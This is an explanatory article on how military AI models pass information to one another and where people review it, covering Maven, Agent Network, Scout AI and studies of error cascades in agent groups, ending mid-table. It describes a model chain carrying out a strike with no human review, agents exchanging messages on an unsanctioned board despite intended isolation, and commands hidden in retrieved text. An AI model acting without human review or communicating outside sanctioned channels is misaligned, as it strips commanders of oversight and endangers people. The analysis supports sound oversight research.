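# Human oversight of information sharing among military AI models

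## What these systems are and where people review them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to label images, summarise reports, draft plans and match weapons to targets. For years, staff often transferred results from one program to the next by hand. The United States in particular is now connecting the programs, so that one AI model's output goes straight into another and a commander sees a plan or a list of options at the end. Human oversight of information sharing among military AI models concerns whether people examine what the models pass to one another or only the final output. Even a careful officer who checks only the final output can approve a well-argued option that rests on a wrong report several steps back, with nothing on the screen to show the error.

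Much of the public evidence consists of press releases, demonstrations and company material. It is fairly clear about what the systems are for, but much less clear about how people use them day to day.

### The basic terms

A *model* is a trained AI system that turns inputs into outputs such as text, labels or plans. A simple military model might label part of a drone video frame "truck". An *agent* is a model with memory, tools and a control loop, which let it pursue a goal over several steps. For example, an officer might tell an agent to watch a port. Each morning, it would query an image archive, compare the ships at the quay with the previous day's and write a note if a tanker had left. In *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, Rickli and Knappe (2026) note that no definition of agentic AI is generally accepted. They treat agency as a matter of degree that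 increases with the complexity of a system's goal and surroundings, and with how far it acts and adapts without supervision.

An *orchestrator* is the agent or program that splits a task, assigns the parts to *subagents* and combines the results. To plan a convoy, it might give the route to one subagent, the fuel to another and the likely ambush sites to a third. A *handoff* is the point at which one model's output becomes another model's input. Aegis-4, a research system at Carnegie Mellon University, divides defensive cyber planning among four agents connected by handoffs. One describes the operational environment, and another lists the intelligence that decision-makers need. The third maps those needs to enemy behaviour and to the network data that would reveal it, and the fourth checks that the sensors are in the right places to collect that data. If the list of needs omits something,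 the later agents can miss it even if they do their own jobs perfectly.

The remaining terms are military and mostly older than the AI. *Command and control* is a commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces, as when a brigade commander orders an artillery battalion to move and hold its fire. A *decision-support system* informs or recommends a decision that a person formally takes. One example is software that ranks aircraft for a strike and leaves the order to an officer. The *common operating picture* is the shared display or record of where forces are and what is happening, such as a map on which air and ground staffs see the same tank column. These categories overlap. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies*, a US Army War College publication, presents automatic generation of the common picture as a way to save planners time. Staff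 at a headquarters that did this would see model output before they had asked any model for advice.

### From sensor report to strike

The public knows more about Maven Smart System than about any other connected military system. The fullest short account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Maven gathers intelligence feeds onto one map and lets users act from it. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, and the data company Palantir is its main software integrator. The version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates roughly 80,000 for 2026, but it extrapolates from Palantir's own claim that the number doubles every six months.

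In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a strike runs roughly as follows. A drone or satellite sends images, and a computer-vision model finds a possible target and puts a yellow box around it on the user's screen. Analysts are responsible for validating such labels. After the user selects the target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The user can compare these by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user then picks one, orders the strike and watches the effect through the same feeds.

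Large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can answer in ordinary prose, have added links to this chain. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that they can take in thousands of computer-vision detections and find patterns across time. In an example that Palantir published in March 2026, detections from drone sensors passed through Maven to an agent, which recommended possible next steps. In this handoff, a vision model produces labels, a language model reasons from them, and a person reads the reasoning. It is unclear from CSIS's account whether an analyst had validated the detections before the agent used them.

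*Human review* means that a person examines an output, and can reject or change it, before it goes into use. Along the route from sensor to strike there are three places for it:

- On the information passed between models (handoff review). An analyst sees that the "missile launcher" in the yellow box is a crane truck and deletes the label before another model builds on it.
- On the plan (plan review). A staff officer reads the proposed course of action, finds that it sends aircraft past an air-defence site, and returns it.
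- On the final decision (decision review). The commander approves or refuses the strike.

The analyst and the commander review different information. The analyst sees one doubtful picture of the crane truck, while the commander sees a target with coordinates, an aircraft and an arrival time, and would have to go back to the picture to find the mistake. Maven has a documented tool for validating labels and a documented step at which a user orders the strike, but their existence doesn't show how thoroughly crews use them under pressure. CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran.

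### Agent Network

The Pentagon's plainest commitment to connected agents dates from 9 January 2026, when the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration has renamed the Department of Defense, issued its AI strategy memorandum. The memorandum set up seven "pace-setting projects" and gave each six months to produce a first demonstration. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to hitting it.)

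The Department of War launched Agent Network on 25 June and describes it in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the project, with Pacific Command, Southern Command and European Command as partners. The two named contractors are Palantir, whose command-and-control work underpins Maven, and Lumbra, which supplies AI orchestration software. The agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". According to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, the first uses will be military decision-making and predictive targeting, and officials want units to draw agents from a common network rather than build their own.

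The Department states that Agent Network will not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders will remain in charge of every decision, which is a promise about decision review. The release doesn't describe any exchanges between agents or anyone who would review them. It is fairly safe to infer that the agents will exchange information, since the Department calls the system an interoperable network and hired a firm that does orchestration. If they do, the Department could keep its promise even if nobody reads anything that passes between the first scan and the finished option. MeriTalk reports that the Department means to keep people in "supervisory roles", which might include handoff review or might mean watching a dashboard.

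Little has been published since. Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network* (2026), an August summary, repeats the June announcement, including its commitments on testing, and still describes the deployment in the future tense. Maven has kept growing, and in September ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) relayed the Pentagon AI chief's account of new uses in logistics, force readiness and budget data. Ordinary staff have also been building their own agents. An unnamed Pentagon source told Breaking Defense, according to Potomac Officers Club, that personnel made over 100,000 semi-autonomous agents in the five weeks after a Google tool for building them became available. An intelligence security official outside the Agent Network program told Defense One (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*) that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge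 and that governing them all will be nearly impossible.

At a conference in October 2026, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, commander of Army Cyber Command, gave a more specific account of how people check agents. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a governance board decides whether an agent may continue a task unsupervised. For now, all the work has a human in the loop, and every team of agents checks in daily with a human team that inspects its work and orders retraining where necessary, according to *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (MeriTalk, 2026). Eubank also claimed that an agent can do in two days what takes an analytics support officer six months. If that ratio were typical, each daily check would have to cover about three months of an officer's output, so the checkers would presumably sample it, since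 they could hardly read it all.

### Thunderforge and Scout AI

Thunderforge applies agents to war planning. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025) reported that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office, gave Scale AI the prototype contract in March 2025, with Anduril's Lattice platform and Microsoft's language models as components. The first users were to be European Command and Indo-Pacific Command (the 2026 release calls the latter Pacific Command). The military wanted software that would summarise large volumes of planning material, draft operation plans and orders, wargame the alternatives automatically and compare their risks.

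A passage quoted from IEEE Spectrum's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* describes several agents that critique a war plan in parallel, across different military domains, and flag weaknesses that human planners neglected. Indo-Pacific Command tried some of the functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) cites a command official who said the exercise was the command's first use of online AI tools for such help. The public record on Thunderforge therefore describes an early prototype in an exercise. The Maritime Executive's *Indo-Pacific Command Gets AI Tools for Wargaming and Operational Planning* reports that the developers said the agents will always work under human oversight. This is a loose assurance from a company. It could be met by plan review alone, in which a planner reads the finished critique, without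 anyone seeing the database queries and simulation results behind it.

In a closed test in central California, a chain of AI models built by the start-up Scout AI carried out an attack with no human intervention after the initial command, according to TechSpot's summary of a report in *Wired*. Someone entered a command phrase into the company's Fury Orchestrator. A model with more than 100 billion parameters (the internal numbers adjusted in training, a rough measure of a model's size) planned the mission and delegated parts of it to models of about 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and on drones. Those models issued commands to the driving and flight software. The vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones, one of which found the target, an unarmed truck, and blew it up.

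The only human judgement in that account came before a plan existed, and none of the three reviews took place between the typed phrase and the explosion. Scout AI ran the demonstration itself and had every reason to make the truck easy to find, so the result shows that this kind of delegation can work once but is little evidence of how often it fails. Scout AI says that its software follows rules of engagement and international law, and that the software needs at least another year of development before deployment. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, favours military adoption of AI but says it is difficult to verify that such models behave reliably.

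### Outside the United States

There is less evidence about other armed forces. CSIS lists NATO allies among the users of Maven, so allied staffs are working with the same kind of machine-labelled map. One Maven function uses a language model to help process the release of intelligence to partners, so AI helps decide what allies receive as well as helping to produce it. The Belfer Center's *AI's New Frontier in War Planning* cites a *Time* report that Palantir's software was responsible for most targeting in Ukraine and that the company placed a software engineer with each battalion. This account is second-hand, and it documents AI in targeting without showing that one model supplied information to another.

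Americans who argue for these systems often cite China. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, a post for Scale AI, Tadross and Jonker (2026) assert that China is reorganising its forces around "command brains". They offer no evidence for this claim, and Scale AI sells what they propose in response.

### The case for connecting models

The best argument for connecting models is the volume of data. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery, and the Pentagon collects far more than Maxar does. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, has said that before such tools his people spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. The current AI chief, Cameron Stanley, recalls eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections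 between them by hand. That work was slow and dull, but it meant that somebody looked at the information every time it moved. A direct connection removes the delay, but it also means nobody glances at the information on the way. Nobody knows how many errors those people caught.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Comparing an exercise with a war favors the newer system, but a hundredfold difference in staffing is large even allowing for that bias.

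Planning is even slower. Tadross and Jonker write that operational plans take two years to write and are often obsolete by the time they are printed. *Beyond Targeting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), suggests that decision-support software would let air forces reconsider the 72-hour timeline for planning daily sorties without losing quality or human judgement. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, by Jensen and Strohmeyer, goes further and describes AI that lets smaller staffs make decisions in minutes rather than days. The Pentagon's AI office funded that report, and Strohmeyer works at Scale AI, so a good part of the case for these systems comes from their buyers and sellers.

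An Air Force experiment of July 2025, DASH-2, is more useful because the service reported the AI's failures as well as its speed. Human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action for a set of targets. Freedberg reports in *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* that AI produced plans about 400 times faster, but that not all of them would have worked. If the general who gave the speed figure meant it per plan, the AI took under a second for each, compared with a little over five minutes for the staff, and someone then has to find out which plans are wrong.

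The January memorandum directs Department of War staff to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. Tadross and Jonker say what this means for review more openly than any official has. They write that commanders who stay "in the loop" and check every packet of data create a "fatal bottleneck", and should move "on the loop", where they set the intent and direct the machine's logic. They are surely right that no commander can read everything, but other people could also review handoffs. Army Cyber Command's board, which decides task by task what still needs a human check, already assumes that people can review some exchanges without reading all of them.

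## How one model's output becomes another's input

Reviewers of handoffs first have to know where they happen. One model can send another a message, or an orchestrator can hand out work and collect the results. Several models can also read and write the same memory or common operating picture, and one model can search records that another produced. Most real systems would mix these routes. Armed forces publish very little about which ones a given system uses, so much of what outsiders know comes from design papers and invented scenarios.

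*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a planning system receives a campaign objective and divides the work among three subagents, one for supply, one for strike options and one for intelligence collection. The orchestrator merges their plans into courses of action. Each plan can be valid on its own even though the three are based on different force positions and timelines.

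Some made-up details show how. Suppose a force has to take a port that a missile battery defends. Its rocket launchers start on the west bank of a river and can hit the battery only from the east bank. The subagents return these plans:

| Subagent | Position of the launchers | Expected day of the strike | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | West bank until day 5 | Day 6 | Deliver fuel to the west bank on day 4 |
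| Strike | East bank by day 3 | Day 3 | Fire on the battery from the east bank |
| Collection | East bank from day 4 | Day 5 | Photograph the battery by drone on day 4 |

Each row makes sense by itself, but when the rows are combined, the launchers fire on day 3 from a bank they cannot reach until they get fuel on day 4. Their target is a battery that no drone has photographed. The three subagents determined their dates in different ways.

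### Direct messages

Military machines exchanged messages long before language models existed. Link 16, the data link that NATO aircraft, ships and air-defence units use, sets strict rules for these messages. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *Introduction to Tactical Digital Information Link J and Quick Reference Guide* (2000), an American military handbook, describes a network that divides every 12 seconds into 1,536 time slots and assigns them to participants in advance. Participants belong to groups with a set function, such as surveillance or air control, which determines the types of message each group carries.

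The tactical messages have a fixed format. According to *Link-16 Data Exchange*, a naval training text, a message normally consists of one to three 70-bit words. Three words hold about as much data as 26 typed characters. The sender fills in fields, such as a position or an identity, whose meaning both ends agreed on beforehand. Anything without a field is lost, including most of the reasons for a judgement. (Link 16 also carries free text, which the Navy uses for voice.) The position in a message may be false, but the receiver will read the same position that the sender wrote.

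Language models can exchange ordinary sentences instead of structured data. In another scenario from Richard and colleagues, subagents at strategic, operational and tactical headquarters pass each other natural-language summaries. When engineers connect two conventional programs, they write down the interface in advance, and a tester can check each program against it. Between agents, the sending model sets the form and content of each message as it generates it, and the receiving model has to interpret the result.

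In the port plan, the strike subagent might send the collection subagent the message "confirm the battery's position before the strike". A fixed-format request would have had a field for the time, but this message gives no date, so the collection subagent takes one from the commander's original timeline, which put the strike on day 5. It replies, also without giving a date, that drones will photograph the battery before the strike. It means before day 5, but the strike subagent takes it to mean before day 3.

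There are good reasons to let one model interpret data for another, despite the risk of losing conflicting readings. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) imagines a language model that combines sensor data and sends the next component a plain-language message that the system is now tracking trucks in an off-grid area. The component can then infer that a radar reading of 45 mph and a camera reading of 38 mph probably belong to one truck. Older software would need hand-written rules for each pair of sensors. A language model could also compare a drone's count of four vehicles with a patrol's report of "a small convoy" and treat the mismatch as a clue. But if the radar and camera had detected two different trucks, the next model would receive a report of only one, without the conflicting reading. Davidovic notes that there is no public evidence that Anduril's Lattice,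 the kind of product she has in mind, runs on such an agent.

Engineers can log messages between models, but the log is useful for review only if somebody reads it before the next model acts. Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) describes a future in which one agent detects a sign of attack and triggers a swarm of others to cross-check it. The system then alerts key personnel and redirects intelligence sensors while it queues up planning and simulation. The sensors may already be pointed elsewhere by the time an officer has read the alert. This is a seller's vision, so it is better evidence of what the industry wants to build than of what any headquarters has.

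### Delegation by an orchestrator

An orchestrator gives a subagent a task and some context, and gets back a finished piece of work. The subagent usually leaves out its assumptions and the options it rejected, because the orchestrator delegates to avoid repeating the work. For the port, the orchestrator might write that the force has enough fuel for the operation, that a strike is possible by day 3, and that drones will cover the battery before the strike. Each statement accurately reflects one of the three plans, and a planner who reads only the orchestrator's paragraph has no reason to object.

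If the merged plan keeps all the dates, an attentive planner could still catch the conflict, and so could an orchestrator instructed to compare them. But Richard and colleagues point out that testing the subagents one at a time would never find it, because no conflict exists until the plans are combined. Rerunning the system may not help much either. They expect two staffs that give the same planning system the same problem to get different options, since each step depends on the one before and small variations build up.

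Human staffs used to put plans together by talking. In an American headquarters, they would most likely catch this conflict while wargaming a course of action. The operations, logistics and intelligence officers go through the plan in order and write what each of them will be doing into one table with a shared time axis. When the operations officer said that the launchers would fire from the east bank on day 3, the logistics officer would have to say that their fuel was due on day 4. They would need no special insight to notice the problem once they heard each other's dates. The intelligence officer would also want to know who had checked the target.

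Richard and colleagues write that the orchestrator now does the coordination that staff once did, and that the checking that came with those exchanges is gone. Staff officers also miss errors, and some meetings catch none. A headquarters could also keep the wargame and start it from the agents' plans, so officers could still compare the dates. The check disappears if commanders treat the merged plan as a replacement for the meeting, which is tempting when the meeting slows planning down.

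Britain's air defences in 1940 had a comparable check earlier in the chain. Women in an underground "filter room" combined reports from radar operators, and headquarters used the verified plots to launch fighters. Scale AI uses this example to argue that agents could do such work far faster. They probably could, but the filter room also let people examine the information before anyone acted on it.

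Newer systems tend to put the human check at the end. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a conceptual design for Brazil's armed forces in which an orchestrator splits a request among specialised agents. Agents from different services may exchange information in joint operations. A human must approve any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems, and the recommendation comes with a chain of evidence leading back to its sources, which is more than a yes-or-no screen would offer. But this approval comes after the agents have exchanged their results, so an officer would have to trace the evidence back to discover, for example, that two agents had used different dates.

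### Shared memory and the common operating picture

Models can also share information without sending each other messages. One writes to a shared store, and others read from it minutes or days later. The store might be a planning system's memory of earlier sessions or the common operating picture that commanders rely on.

The US military is moving its shared picture of operations onto this kind of foundation. Stanley's congressional testimony, *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), describes a platform at European Command that turns Maven into an AI-powered command-and-control system to replace the older common operating picture. A separate War Data Platform is to be the "single source of truth" for warfighting and intelligence. Stanley puts Maven's users at over 50,000, from forward-deployed operators up to the President, so this is the route that people see most. But they see only a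 symbol on a map or a line in a record, and Stanley doesn't explain whether the display distinguishes what a sensor detected from what a model inferred.

An observation and an inference can look identical in storage. Suppose that on Monday night the planning system receives one report that engineers have finished a bridge and another that the launchers have left camp. It infers that the launchers will be on the east bank by day 3 and saves the line "launchers: east bank, day 3". The line includes neither the word "probably" nor the two reports behind the inference. On Tuesday the strike subagent reads it alongside positions that the units themselves reported, and plans a strike for day 3.

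People also inherit these entries. Richard and colleagues describe a system that maintains the picture for a group of warships while the officers on watch change. It passes its inferences and the original observations to the next watch without marking which is which, so the relieving officer can't tell how far to trust the picture. In a spoken handover, the outgoing officer might say that a contact is probably a tanker but that nobody has seen it since midnight. The relieving officer could then send something to look, but would have much less reason to question a tanker symbol on a screen.

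Wiping the memory at each change of watch would remove the problem and much of the benefit. Davidovic describes an agent whose memory includes a six-hour-old entry marking a sector as low-threat. The agent matches new radar data to a pattern that came before an ambush in a previous engagement, and raises the threat level. An officer on a new watch might well have missed that connection. But the low-threat mark and the comparison with the ambush could themselves be earlier inferences, and an officer who sees only the new threat level can't check either. Researchers usually propose recording where each entry came from, but this would help only if the system did so when it created the entry.

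### Searching another model's records

To find out when the launchers will cross the river, the supply subagent searches a logistics database. It finds last week's movement table, which puts the crossing on day 5, but misses a newer table in a system it didn't query. The planner sees a fuel delivery on day 4 and would have to open the search log to discover that the date came from an old document. The search also returns only what matches the query, so it may leave out a warning a few pages after the matching text.

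Older software could search only the sources its designers had connected to it, using queries they had largely foreseen. An agent can decide for itself where to look next. On the warships, the system can draw on surface radar, aircraft, submarine sonar and allied reports, and it chooses which to query by estimating where the picture has gaps. If it misses a gap, it sends no query, and that part of the sea looks quiet. Richard and colleagues regard the choice of what to query as a decision right because it determines what information the commander has to reason with, and headquarters often transfer this right without deciding to. Davidovic adds that an agent that isn't confident enough in a target could assign another sensor without consulting its operator.

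Davidovic thinks these choices are often the main reason one target is hit rather than another. This seems right for targets that appear only because an agent searched for them. It is less clear for a fixed site that analysts have watched for months, because people have had time to form their own view.

The contents of the records are changing too. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* tells staff that they can build agents to generate after-action reports automatically. Another agent might then search those reports. In one of Davidovic's examples, an agent reads in an after-action report that enemy vehicles gathered near a tree line around dusk, matches this with heat readings from the night before, and flags a probable threat. If a model had drafted the report, the agent would be treating a model's paraphrase as a witness statement, and two models would stand between the officer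 who receives the warning and whoever saw the vehicles. No public source shows this happening in targeting, but it could start with one office automating its reports without asking who reads them.

The text a model retrieves in a search can contain instructions as well as information. Richard and colleagues cite research in which language models followed commands hidden in retrieved text. An adversary who got a sentence into the right document might therefore influence an agent without contacting it. A format check wouldn't catch this, because the text would be correctly formatted.

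### Agents and tools added after approval

Approval normally covers a particular set of models, data sources and tools, but that set can change within days. During the 2026 war in Iran, Stanley reports, Maven's developers added new sources of signals intelligence and met Central Command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours. That speed is valuable to a command at war, but it means that models downstream may have been working from information that nobody had considered when the system passed its tests.

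The number of agents is growing even faster on GenAI.mil, the Department of War's general AI platform. Stanley told Congress in May 2026 that it had deployed over 60,000. On 23 June his office, CDAO (2026), put the figure at hundreds of thousands within the platform's first six months, though the two counts may not cover the same things. Staff can build agents and share them with their teams for immediate use. The underlying models also change. In September, the Air Force's Personnel Center (2026) announced that ChatGPT and Grok had been added to the platform alongside Google's Gemini. Most of the agents probably do office work, and there is no public evidence that they feed targeting systems. But their growth shows how quickly a list of approved agents would go out of date.

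Adding one agent can change which agents exchange information with each other. Suppose someone adds a river-crossing subagent to the port planner after its approval. The strike subagent starts taking its crossing date from the new subagent, which is an improvement, while the supply subagent continues to search the old movement tables. Both had worked as intended on the day of the test. The planner's screen looks the same as before, but any remaining conflict now has a different cause.

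Coalitions make this harder because the participants answer to different governments. In Richard and colleagues' coalition scenario, each country's system acts as a subagent and sends natural-language summaries to a coalition orchestrator, which combines them for joint decisions. Each country has its own rules of engagement, secrecy rules and chain of authority. Suppose the launchers at the river belong to an ally, whose system reports that they are "available from day 3, subject to national approval". The orchestrator shortens this to "available from day 3". The ally's officers see what their system sent, and the coalition commander sees the merged plan. Secrecy rules may prevent either side from reading everything in between, so the omission could go unnoticed until the ally refuses to fire.

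Richard and colleagues argue that the seemingly technical job of connecting a new country's system also changes who communicates with whom, without any national authority having a say, and makes it less clear what each country is responsible for. Their coalition is hypothetical, but according to Stanley, the United States, NATO and the European Union already use a common digital environment to coordinate training and security assistance for Ukraine. He presents an agent project with European Command as the next step after shared environments of this kind, but doesn't say that allied agents will exchange information there.

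In all of these cases somebody built or approved the connection. In a report for the AI evaluation organisation METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board during a civilian test at OpenAI in July. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. The test involved no military system and doesn't show how often this would happen in one, but it does mean reviewers can't assume that a diagram of approved connections shows every exchange.

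## How errors grow and repeat as models pass information on

Suppose a plan goes through ten handoffs, each with a 97% chance of being right. If errors at different handoffs are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.97 to the tenth power, or about 74%. About one plan in four would contain an error, even though each part would do well if tested alone. With 20 handoffs, only about 54% of plans would be free of errors.

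Checks at the handoffs help a lot. If a check catches and corrects 80% of the errors, the error rate at each handoff falls from 3% to 0.6%, and information passes through the whole chain correctly about 94% of the time. This assumes the check never changes something that was right.

A single check on the finished plan could do equally well if the reviewer caught and fixed 80% of the bad plans, which would make about 95% of all plans right. But 80% is much harder to reach at the end, because an analyst at the first handoff can compare a label with the photograph, while the final reviewer sees a coherent plan built on that label. If the final reviewer catches and fixes only 30% of bad plans, about 82% of all plans are right. The case for handoff review therefore depends on where errors are easiest to see, which these calculations don't show.

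All these figures assume that errors are independent, but in practice they often aren't. If the same few confusing reports cause errors at every handoff, the errors are concentrated in the same few plans, and more plans are right than the figures suggest, up to 97% in the extreme case. But checks become less effective, because a checker that also finds those reports confusing will miss the errors they cause. The multiplication also ignores what later models do with an error, which they can repair or copy into several branches of the plan. Researchers have started to measure both effects in groups of language models, so far on civilian tasks such as coding, arithmetic and general knowledge.

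### How one error spreads

An *error cascade* is the spread of one error to several models that reuse each other's outputs. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) treated a group of agents as a network and followed one false statement through it. They counted an agent as having adopted the statement if its output asserted or depended on it. An agent that wrote a strike plan assuming a false date for a river crossing would count, even if the plan never mentioned the river.

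They use three measures:

- The *adoption probability* is the chance that a given agent has adopted the statement by a given round, which they estimate from repeated runs.
- *Error coverage* is the average of the adoption probabilities across all the agents.
- *False consensus* occurs when coverage rises above a chosen threshold and stays there for a set number of rounds, so a brief slip doesn't count.

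Their model updates each agent's adoption probability, s, once per round:

s(next) = (1 − δ) × s + (1 − s) × [1 − (1 − β × s₁)(1 − β × s₂)…]

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the adoption probabilities of the agents whose messages it reads. β is the chance that an agent that has adopted the statement passes it to a given reader, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it. Suppose an agent that hasn't adopted the statement reads two others, each with an adoption probability of 50%, and β is 0.4. Each of the two fails to pass it on with probability 0.8, so both fail with probability 0.64, and the reader has a 36% chance of adopting the false statement in that round. A third such agent would raise this to about 49%.

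In the model, an error that is still rare will grow if β × ρ is greater than δ. Here ρ, the spectral radius of the network's connection matrix, measures how strongly the connections feed back into one another. In a group of five agents that all read each other, ρ is 4. For such a group the researchers estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025, which makes β × ρ about 1.48, or nearly 60 times δ. These estimates come from tracking a meaningless codeword, so they describe how freely text travels through the group, and a false belief might travel less easily.

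The condition doesn't work for the simplest arrangement, a one-way chain. Nothing feeds back in such a chain, so ρ is zero and the formula predicts no growth. But in the same tests, coverage in a one-way chain reached about 92%. An error can do damage without multiplying if each agent passes it to the next. Xie and colleagues call a related risk score a heuristic and warn against using it as a calibrated predictor.

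Their main experiment used six common frameworks for building groups of agents, with three or four agents in each group. The researchers put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's standing instructions. In five of the six frameworks the error reached every agent, and in the sixth it reached an average of 89.2% of agents. Some groups included an agent to review the others' work, but this didn't reliably stop the spread. However, language models learn to follow their standing instructions, so they are more likely to accept an error placed there than an ordinary mistake in a message.

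In the two frameworks with a central coordinator, an error that began with the coordinator reached every agent. When the error began with a worker, the infection rate was 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other. A military orchestrator would be in the same position as the coordinator, so a mistake in its first reading of the commander's objective could do far more harm than a mistake by one subagent.

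The experiment also measured how much contaminated work had built up by the time someone intervened, which averaged 1.0 rounds at step 2 and 3.9 at step 6. This increase is close to true by definition, since later interventions leave more time for errors to accumulate, and it doesn't show that agents resist correction. But it does give a sense of how much more work a late correction involves. A planner who fixes a crossing date early changes one line, but once the supply, strike and collection subagents have all planned around the date, someone has to redo three plans.

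### When errors fade

In another test, Xie and colleagues inserted a plain false claim into the agents' messages, and it almost never reached the final product. The main exception was one combination of framework and task, where the claim got through in 46.7% of runs. An adversary can succeed far more often by making a corrupted message look like an official instruction or a security warning. Richard and colleagues write that whether an error grows or fades depends more on the arrangement of the agents than on the error. That seems too strong, because the arrangement stayed the same in these tests and the results depended mostly on the wording.

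The best evidence for fading comes from *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel et al., 2026). Hallucinations are fluent statements that are false or unsupported. The researchers ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics ranging from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own answer. The researchers split every answer into single claims, compared these with reference facts, had a language model judge them as well, and combined the results into a hallucination score from 0 to 1.

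Their *amplification factor* is the last agent's score divided by the first agent's. A value below 1 means that errors faded along the chain.

| Length of chain | First score | Last score | Amplification factor | Change in factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 0.413 | 0.345 | 0.837 | 0.795 to 0.790 |
| Three agents | 0.422 | 0.272 | 0.645 | 0.789 to 0.769 |

Changes to individual claims help explain why accuracy fell slightly even as hallucinations decreased. From one agent to the next, 35.2% of claims were corrected versions of earlier errors, 19.4% were weaker versions of those errors, 21.3% remained errors, and 7.3% got worse. But agents also deleted 11.4% of claims and wrongly "corrected" 3.8% that had been right. An agent can lower its hallucination score by saying less, which is dangerous when the message is a warning.

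The averages for each model imply that GPT-5.3 always went first in the three-agent runs and LLaMA-3-70B always went third. Some of the improvement may therefore be only because LLaMA makes fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.3. A further comparison with the models in different orders suggests this isn't the whole explanation. When GPT-5.3 went last, the final score was about 0.33, compared with 0.42 when it wrote the first answer. So later agents probably remove some errors, but fewer than the headline figure implies.

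Whether later agents can correct an error also depends on what they know. A language model can recognise a false account of photosynthesis because its training data includes thousands of others, but that data includes nothing about where a particular missile battery moved last night. If a message gives the wrong position, a downstream agent can correct it only if it has access to the image, another sensor or a contradictory report. This is an inference from the civilian results, since nobody has published a comparable test on military reports. It fits one comparison in *Hallucination Cascade*, in which a single model that looked up outside documents reached an accuracy of 0.815, higher than the three-agent chain.

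### How the arrangement changes the error rate

A central coordinator can spread its own errors, but it can also stop other agents' errors. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared several arrangements of agents and found that agents working separately corrected none of each other's errors. An orchestrator that cross-checked its subagents' reasoning before combining it could detect and correct logical inconsistencies. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites error-amplification factors of 17.2 for the separate agents and 4.4 for those with a central orchestrator.

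These are a different kind of factor from the one in the hallucination study. *Biological Motifs* defines its factor as the group's chance of failure divided by one agent's chance of failure. By that definition, ten handoffs with a 3% error rate have a factor of about 8.8, because the group fails 26% of the time. The 80% check lowers the factor to just under 2. If errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, the factor can never exceed the number of agents, so a factor of 17.2 would require at least 18 agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* also gives an amplification of only 4.6% for separate agents, evidently on a different measure. The 17.2 figure therefore doesn't show that working separately makes a final answer 17 times more likely to be wrong.

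The roughly fourfold difference between the two arrangements is large, and it is more informative than either number alone. Smaller differences should be treated with suspicion. Richard and colleagues cite a review in which the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the normal variation between runs.

An orchestrator can correct an error only if it detects an inconsistency. If one subagent reports a bridge as open and another reports it as closed, the orchestrator can investigate. If both read the same outdated map, their reports will agree, and the cross-check won't catch any error that came from the map.

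### The kinds of failure

Agents working together can fail in other ways besides getting facts wrong. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) sorted failures into 14 types, or modes. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), their collection contains 1,642 records of runs from seven frameworks. A language model labelled the records, so some labels may be wrong. The examples in the right-hand column below are invented.

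| Category | The modes | A military example |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognising when to stop | An agent that should only plan routes starts to recommend targets |
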